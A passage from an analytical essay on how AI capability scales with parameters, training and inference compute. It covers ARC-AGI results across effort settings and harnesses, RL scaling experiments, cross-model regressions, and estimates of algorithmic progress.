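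This calculation assumes that the system always recognises a correct answer. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer accepted. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p and f are both 1 percent, this is about 50 percent, although the attempts almost certainly include a correct answer. Voting can do even worse. If the model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks where checking an answer is easy and reliable.

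### OpenAI's o1 charts and the brute-force comparison

In 2024, OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy, one plotting it against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both show nearly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis, but the compute axes have no numbers.

Toby Ord, who considers exponentially rising costs a sign of poor scaling, argues that such a chart cannot by itself show whether a model is reasoning well or using brute force. He compares it with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the best attempt. Its curves also looked fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20 and 80 percent. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he thinks the published charts give little evidence of this.

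One reply is that the two kinds of curve measure different things. The repeated-sampling curve counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it depends on a perfect checker, whereas a reasoning model has to give one answer. Even if the two curves were identical, the reasoning model would therefore be better on problems whose answers are hard to check.

Another reply compares these charts with Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Chips have followed this pattern, and few people consider their progress disappointing. However, Wright's law is a power law, whereas accuracy in the o1 charts rises only with the logarithm of compute. This objection is weaker if accuracy is converted to odds, which can rise as a power of compute.

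Ord proposes a more informative test: running both models and a brute-force baseline over the same range of compute. A better method might shift the curve to the left, so that each score takes less compute, or it might make the curve steeper or raise the level at which it flattens. He considers a leftward shift the least impressive of these, because it reduces an exponential compute requirement only by a constant factor. By June 2025, OpenAI's models seemed to follow similar S-curves, with costs about 50 times lower than in the first o1 results. This is evidence that the constant a in Altman's formula rose, but it is little evidence about the slope b.

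Comparing models at different levels of compute can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored about 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, up from 32 percent for o1. But the high setting of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low setting of o1, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Ord estimated that o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. In January 2025 he expected it to take years, though probably fewer than five, for AI to reach that score at human cost.

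Costs may have fallen faster than he expected. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list from the foundation that runs the test, shows Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scoring 87.5 percent in August 2026. The list doesn't include costs, but a model with 27 billion parameters is very unlikely to cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Neither parameter count nor inference compute explains this change, and better training probably contributed much of it.

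### Scores at different effort settings

Spending more on reasoning did not reliably help even in 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, ARC Prize measured 6.5 percent for o3 at $0.83 per task and 4.9 percent for o3-pro at $7.55, nine times the cost. Both scores are so close to zero that the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that the extra spending helped.

How a system used its compute mattered more than how much it used. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the spread of refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises a candidate solution to one task in response to feedback. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about $0.20 per task. Its developers built it for this competition, so its score is weak evidence of general capability, but it scored far above o3-pro at about a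 fortieth of the cost. Among more expensive systems, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task for a single model and 54 percent at $30 for a refinement system. That is about 14 points per tenfold increase in cost, though part of the gain may come from different underlying models.

By 2026, leading models scored near the top of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and the highest effort settings added little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that going from high to maximum effort raised the Anthropic model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3 to 90.4 percent and left its ARC-AGI-1 score at 97.5 percent. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model solved eight only at maximum effort and three only at high effort. If each of these 11 tasks had been equally likely to be solved at either setting, maximum effort would have solved at least eight of them about one time in nine.

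The pattern also appears on longer tasks. OpenAI reported a best score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in 55 fields. The results imply a score of 51.9 at medium effort, only 1.7 points lower. The test is far from saturated, so a ceiling on scores cannot explain the small gain.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, curves joining one model's results at different effort settings typically level off as thinking time increases. A straight line against log compute therefore fits poorly at the top of a model's range, as it did for chess programs with long thinking times. Repeated-sampling curves also level off, but only near 100 percent if every problem is solvable and the checker is perfect. Levelling off well below that would be evidence against a simple brute-force model with a perfect checker.

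### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

Ord later used the two o1 charts to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. The line for training rises about half as steeply as the line for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The estimate is based on one model and one subject. Reinforcement learning can still use less compute overall for a model that answers many questions, because training happens once while the extra inference compute is needed for every answer. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex, though training was much more effective relative to search there.

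Other researchers have fitted curves to controlled training runs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Khatri and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues, that found regular relations between performance and the compute used for reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on mathematics. They found that larger models used compute and data more efficiently, and their fitted curve levels off, according to *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026).

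A ceiling changes forecasts considerably. Take a hypothetical model that starts at 30 percent and approaches a ceiling of 70 percent along the curve

score = 30 + 40 / (1 + m/C)

where C is the reinforcement-learning compute and m is the compute that gives half the possible gain. The score is 34 percent at a tenth of m, 50 percent at m and 66 percent at ten times m. These three points lie on a straight line against log compute, and extending it predicts 83 percent at a hundred times m. The curve gives less than 70 percent. Two tenfold increases with equal gains are therefore weak evidence that a third will bring the same gain.

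The repeated-sampling formula suggests one reason for a ceiling. Many current methods score each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing about which attempts to prefer when they all fail or all succeed. If p is 0.1 percent, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. A developer can therefore keep spending compute on a fixed set of problems after the model has stopped learning much from them.

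Wang and colleagues avoided this limit by generating logic puzzles of controlled difficulty. Each puzzle gives a set of facts and rules and asks which of several conclusions follows. They varied the depth of the proof, meaning the number of successive steps, and measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. The result was a power law:

training steps ∝ depth^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 when the rules used only "if-then", and rose to 2.60 when they also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training in the simplest setting and six times as much in the most complex. Ten times the training multiplies the depth by about 9 in the simplest setting and 2.4 in the most complex. On this measure, capability rises as a power of training, not logarithmically.

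The exponents might be higher if measured in FLOP, because deeper puzzles probably need longer answers and so more compute per training step. Training on the most complex puzzles raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. The benefit kept growing during training, whereas with simpler puzzles it soon levelled off. When performance levels off in an experiment, the training problems may therefore be the cause.

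Tabacof and Joglekar examined how the gain depends on model size. They trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 billion to 31 billion effective parameters, to act as sellers in contract negotiations. A score of 1 is the best possible deal for the seller, and failure to agree scores −0.3. With the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, the gains over the original models were:

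| Effective parameters | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.001 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.023 |
| 12 billion | 0.063 |
| 31 billion | 0.078 |

The larger models gained more, but they also used more compute per step, and the two smallest have a different architecture. Each result comes from one training run. For these reasons, the researchers did not fit a scaling law. However, they cite earlier work in which larger models benefited less from reinforcement learning with a fixed learned reward.

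Tripling the learning rate raised the 4.5-billion-parameter model's score by 0.081 after the same number of steps. Neither parameter count nor the planned amount of training reflects that difference. Still, reinforcement learning did not make up for all the differences between the original models. With the higher learning rate, the smallest model scored 0.460, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 before any reinforcement learning.

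### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The software that connects a model to its task, called a harness, can matter more than the model's effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A system has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. The harness determines what information the model receives at each turn and what remains from earlier turns.

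OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

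OpenAI then kept the reasoning between turns and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and did not report the effect of each setting separately. But its explanation fits the fall in tokens, because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions does not have to work them out again.

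ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
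|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Every run used the same parameters, so neither parameter count nor training compute can explain any of the variation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

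Cost is an unusual proxy here because the most expensive runs were among the worst. In both harnesses, maximum effort cost less than no effort, probably because more thought before each action leads to fewer actions, and the model must process the game's history again for every action. Total inference compute can therefore fall as effort per turn rises.

ARC Prize doesn't measure how much of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent comes from compute. Its figures suggest that more total compute explains none of it, since the run that scored 99.9 percent cost 28 percent less. Across all effort settings, the adapter also used 49 percent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same setting. Prices need not follow FLOP, and the token comparison leaves out games that only one harness solved, but both comparisons still count against more compute as the explanation. The adapter seems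 to make better use of compute by preserving its results.

The share of a score gain attributed to the effort setting depends on whether effort or the harness is changed first. Going from no effort in the Standard harness to maximum effort in the adapter raises the score by 63.4 points. Effort accounts for 27.5 of those points (43 percent) if it is changed first, but only 1.9 points (3 percent) if the harness is changed first, partly because the score is then already close to its limit.

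People disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the adapter to show what a model can do with its provider's own features. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons unequal and asked developers to report settings and costs clearly.

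Mixing the two kinds of score can badly distort an estimate of progress. News reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness. A forecaster who fitted the 7.8 and 99.9 percent scores against training compute would attribute the effect of the harness to training.

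Models from companies other than OpenAI have the same problem. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent but completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, without naming the harnesses. Scores this close to the maximum can no longer show much about how capability grows with compute at the frontier.

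## Comparisons across released models and across tasks

Comparisons of released models cover far more developers, sizes and tasks than any controlled experiment. But the developers chose different data and methods, and many increased parameters and training compute together, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains a difference in capability.

### Why parameters and compute are hard to separate

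Taking logarithms of the formula C = 6ND gives

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

When developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, log C equals twice log N plus a constant, so the two are perfectly correlated. If scores rise by 20 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, they also rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The scores are equally consistent with a gain from size, from data or from both, and adding more models with the same ratio of data to parameters doesn't help. The same problem arises if all the models train on the same number of tokens, because log C then equals log N plus a constant.

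Sparse models and different ratios of tokens to parameters make it possible to separate the effects of parameter count (N) and training compute (C), but the estimates are still imprecise. If model sizes have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the ratio of tokens to parameters varies independently with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, log N and log C still have a correlation of 0.97. At that correlation, measuring their separate effects with the same precision takes about 17 times as many models as it would if they were uncorrelated.

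Where the data allow, one can regress scores on log N and log D together. If only compute matters, the two coefficients should be equal, because a tenfold increase in either N or D raises compute tenfold. If only parameters matter, the coefficient on log D should be zero.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families and regressed their accuracy on parameter count, number of training tokens, and whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. In each of the 192 short test passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, either in the first character's presence or absence. The model completes a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (standard error 2), while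 the number of training tokens had no significant effect. The three factors together explained 44 percent of the variation in accuracy.

This result favours parameter count, but not decisively. A coefficient can fail to reach significance because it is estimated imprecisely, and rejecting compute would require showing that the two coefficients differ. Models in one family also tend to share their training data, so token counts vary mainly between families, which differ in other ways too. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5 percent, compared with about 83 percent for people, and beat the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

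### Capability within and across model families

Some researchers predict benchmark scores directly from compute. Owen (2024) pooled public models from different families and found that a logistic curve in log compute predicted their scores better than a straight line did. Pooling treats compute as equally effective in every family, which is rarely true.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allowed families to differ. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. One component, close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three captured about 97 percent. For model m in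 family f, they described each component S as

S = θ × log(C) + ν

where θ and ν depend on the family. Within each family, the main component rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, as one would expect when some train on ordinary web text and others mainly on code.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because a family often has only three to five models and a straight line fits so few points easily. It also isn't evidence that compute is a better predictor than parameter count. The compute figures for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, both imply about 2 trillion training tokens, so log N fits exactly as well as log C in that family.

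Ruan and colleagues tested their method on tasks where earlier researchers thought abilities appeared suddenly at a certain scale, such as unscrambling words. They fitted curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves only to models with at most a quarter of that compute. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. They also published predictions in advance and checked them on 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. But the components come from each model's scores on other tests, so forecasters must still start from compute when a model doesn't exist yet.

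Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that these components partly measure model size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Logistic curves in log parameter count explained between 12 percent of the variation (on a puzzle about who is lying) and 52 percent (on recognising humorous edits to names). The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. So models differ in some general ability that parameter count does not capture, and that ability may reflect data, training compute or fine-tuning.

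Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size influences several underlying capabilities, and each test measures them with error. For each task, he predicted the top fifth of scores from the rest. The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using his own model. Parameter count did worst on all 19 tasks, but the difference between the other two methods was not statistically significant. Many of the models on the leaderboard he used are modified versions of the same base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

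### Splitting capability between compute, developer and date

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression is

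log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures methods that spread across the industry, the developer effect captures a company's own advantages, and the model effect is what remains. The estimate of β is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which raises a score from 50 to 69 percent, or from 90 to 95 percent.

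The regression explains 53 percent of the variation. Compute accounts for 32 percentage points, the developer for 14 and the release period for about 7. The remaining 47 percent reflects differences between individual models. Even among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute.

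A single slope may not fit models of all sizes. The slope β was 0.47 among 61 larger models from major developers and 1.10 among 61 smaller ones, so returns to compute may shrink with scale even when capability is measured in log-odds. Errors in the compute figures could also flatten the slope for larger models, since companies disclose less about many of them.

Two comparisons from the study show how the regression divides a change in performance. The contributions are in log-odds:

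| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, adjusted for guessing | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute, FLOP | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, the estimated contribution of compute is larger than the entire gain, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale is the main source of progress. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the analysis uses an outside estimate. If that estimate were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would be 2.1 and the model effect −0.5. Leaving out all 16 models with estimates from the same source did not change the broad result, but it also removed the most advanced models.

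Minitron 4B slightly outperformed Flan UL2, an older and larger model, with one-fiftieth of the compute. This comparison exaggerates the saving. Nvidia made Minitron by pruning another larger model and training the result to imitate it, but the compute figure implies only about 100 billion training tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to produce the original model.

### Slopes on different tasks

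The studies use different measures of size and capability, so their slopes can't all go on one scale:

| Task | Models | Predictor | Gain per tenfold increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | 93 | Total parameters | 15.9 points | 0.91 |
| False beliefs (Trott and colleagues) | 41 | Parameters | About 8 points | 0.44, with tokens and instruction training |
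| MMLU-Pro (Mertens and colleagues) | 809 | Training compute | Odds × 2.2 | 0.53, with developer and period |
| 19 reasoning tasks (Kearns) | 4,395 | Parameters | Varies | 0.12 to 0.52 |

R² also depends on the range of model sizes. The models in the test of rare facts run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, or four orders of magnitude. Over such a range, even a loose relationship can explain most of the variation.

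#### Factual recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* asks models 1,400 questions in seven groups, from familiar facts to very obscure ones, such as the research area of a little-cited computer scientist. The study scores models on the 1,311 questions that passed a check for ambiguity. The gain from tenfold more parameters depends strongly on how obscure the facts are:

| Group, from most familiar to most obscure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
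|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Small models already get most of the familiar facts right, and even the largest open models get few of the most obscure ones right. The overall slope of 15.9 points is the average of these seven slopes. The nearly straight line against log parameters therefore comes from adding up S-curves centred on different model sizes, as in the repeated-sampling example with mixed problems.

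Across the study's 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and active parameters only 41 percent. Since compute per token depends on active parameters, this is some evidence that storage matters more than compute for these scores, in line with the controlled experiments on recall. The study does not compare parameter count with training compute, which would face the collinearity problem.

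The choice of questions also favours larger models. The researcher sorted questions by whether each of six models, ordered mostly by size, could answer them. He dropped a question if a larger model in this series got it wrong and a smaller one got it right, which removed about 15 percent of the candidates. Some of these were probably ambiguous, but the filter would also remove questions about facts that a small model had learned and a large one had not.

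#### Inferring hidden parameter counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the parameter counts, training tokens or training compute of their leading models. Analysts often estimate size from a model's price and speed, but these also depend on the hardware, the number of requests processed together and the numerical precision of the stored parameters. Analysts can also estimate size from a model's factual knowledge, because each parameter can store only a limited amount of information.

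*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reverses its fitted line to convert scores into sizes. When the researcher left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two. Some of the errors were much larger. The table gives the largest ones, along with GLM-4 as a more typical case:

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Approximate score | Score expected from total | Implied size |
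|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 67% | 54% | 490 billion |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 62–63% | 54% | 245–295 billion |
| GLM-4 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 51% | 48% | 46 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 44% | 57% | 18 billion |

Llama 4 Scout has the most total parameters in the table and the lowest score. The score matches its active parameter count almost exactly, but this could be a coincidence. The study suggests that Scout declines to answer many questions, and a refusal earns no points.

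Refusals also distort the estimates for closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an implied size of about 1.3 trillion parameters without extended reasoning, Opus 4.7 about 540 billion and Opus 4.8 about 240 billion. The later models refuse far more often, so the decline is weak evidence that Anthropic made them smaller. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. The true uncertainty is wider, because the line is based on only two open models above one trillion parameters.

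*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a lower bound on a model's total parameters from how accurately it predicts the next word in fragments of well-known texts. More accurate predictions mean that the model has memorised more, which requires more parameters. The texts, such as classic literature and religious texts, appear in almost every developer's training data, which avoids the problem of models that never encountered a fact. Nikolić found that the bounds put models from the same company in the expected order of size. The bounds rose sharply between generations at some companies and stayed under a ceiling at others. They do not show how much larger a model is than its bound, because a developer can train a large model without making it memorise these texts.

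#### Reasoning, mathematics and language

Compute predicts mathematics scores less tightly than MMLU-Pro scores. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and shared progress grew from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers specifically targeted mathematics. Suitable data and fine-tuning can produce a large gain on one subject while adding little to total compute.

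Parameter count can fail even to rank models on a narrow task. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested three small models on whether one sentence follows from another in 15 African languages. The models had about 118 million, 278 million and 560 million parameters and scored 41.0, 54.5 and 52.3 percent. The two larger models did not differ significantly overall, but the gap between them varied widely by language. The largest scored 14.5 points higher than the middle one in Amharic and 22 points lower in Igbo. Differences in training data are a likely cause, but three models are too few to confirm it.

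#### Length of task completed

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, present the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They fitted a single capability score for each of 179 models to 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks, without using compute or release dates. The score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks that had enough data. Their fitted relation is

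time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6.

This gives a rough slope per tenfold increase in compute. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. If compute caused all the progress, a tenfold increase would add 0.9 units and lengthen the horizon about 27-fold. But if better algorithms also tripled effective compute each year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, and a tenfold increase in it would add 0.5 units and lengthen the horizon only sixfold. The trend over time can't show which calculation is right, because compute and algorithms improved together, as they did in chess. Longer reasoning also contributed to recent gains, and neither calculation counts it separately.

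### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Among recent models, the clearest failure of training compute as a measure of capability is its ranking of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier in 2025, so training compute would rank GPT-4.5 higher. But on the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The difference of 0.56 is about a year's progress at the frontier, and under their formula it corresponds to a time horizon about eight times as long.

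Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, so some of the gap between them comes from inference compute and from training the model to use it. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini also outrank GPT-4.5, scoring 2.16 and 2.29 at high effort. Total training compute is probably as poor a proxy for capability here as parameter count, although OpenAI has disclosed neither for any of these models.

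Reasoning cannot explain every reversal. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that answers directly, scores 1.66 on the same scale, slightly above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. GPT-4o scores 1.77, but it does worse than GPT-4 on rare facts, with 65.4 percent compared with 68.6 percent. Perhaps OpenAI made GPT-4o smaller and trained it better, so it lost some stored facts while improving on most other tests. Differences in how often the two models refuse to answer could also contribute.

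### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute a new method saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain f(C) so that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old one on C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

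Published results imply quite different yearly rates:

| Basis of the estimate | Quantity saved | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024): 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023 | Training compute | 2.5-fold |
| The same, reduced tenfold for possible bias | Training compute | 2.0-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models: 7.5-fold over about 1.6 years | Training compute | 3.5-fold |
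| Mertens and colleagues, major developers only: 2.2-fold | Training compute | 1.6-fold |
| The "Densing Law": doubling every 3.5 months | Parameters | 11-fold |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the usual summary of the 2024 work, about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a correction for bias from a later critique. It addresses another case of collinearity, in which models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, so a regression can credit algorithms with some of the effect of scale. The estimate for major developers is too imprecise to rule out zero shared progress.

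Unlike the other rows, the last one measures parameter count. According to the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three and a half months. Developers can achieve part of this reduction by training small models on far more data, which doesn't save training compute. A 7-billion-parameter model that matches an older 70-billion-parameter one therefore doesn't necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train.

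The saving also doesn't extend to rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given parameter count, scores rose by only 1.6 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero, whereas the Densing Law would have predicted about 15. Newer small models may reason as well as older large ones, but they don't seem to recall many more rare facts than older models of the same size.

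Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers and removed one later improvement at a time, such as a better activation function, normalisation method or optimiser. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings would come to 21.7-fold relative to an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

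The change from LSTMs to transformers saved more compute at larger scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the compute levels of 2023 and adding other known improvements gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and the later rebalancing of parameters and data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

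If the result holds, there is no single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer keeps the same transformer design and only adds compute each year. Its method appears to become more efficient when compared with an LSTM, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, but it shows no algorithmic progress when compared with an earlier transformer. A small developer also gains much less than a large one from the same discovery, so a frontier estimate would overstate the progress available to small developers.

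### Effective compute and circularity

Effective compute multiplies physical compute by a factor M for better methods:

effective compute = M × C

With M = 7.5, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2024 counts as equal to one trained on 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2023. The adjustment makes models from different years easier to compare, but it becomes circular if researchers calculate M from the same capability they want to explain.

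To convert any effect in Mertens and colleagues' regression into a compute factor, one divides it by β and raises 10 to the result. GPT-4.5's model effect of −1.3, for example, gives a factor of about 1/44. If one converts the period, developer and model effects of every model this way, log effective compute predicts every score perfectly. The R² rises from 0.53 to 1, but only because M now contains all the errors. Mertens and colleagues don't claim such a fit, and they keep the effects separate so that readers can see how much physical compute explains by itself.

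Ruan and colleagues similarly express a model's capability as the number of FLOP that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. They use this convenient unit to predict performance on other tasks. But a linear relationship between capability and this quantity would hold by definition, so it would not show how much compute the developer used.

Researchers can avoid the circle in two ways. They can measure M in controlled training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues did, and then apply it to models not used in the measurement. They can also estimate M from one set of models or tasks and test it on another. Both methods require the physical compute of the test models, which only the developers know for most leading systems.
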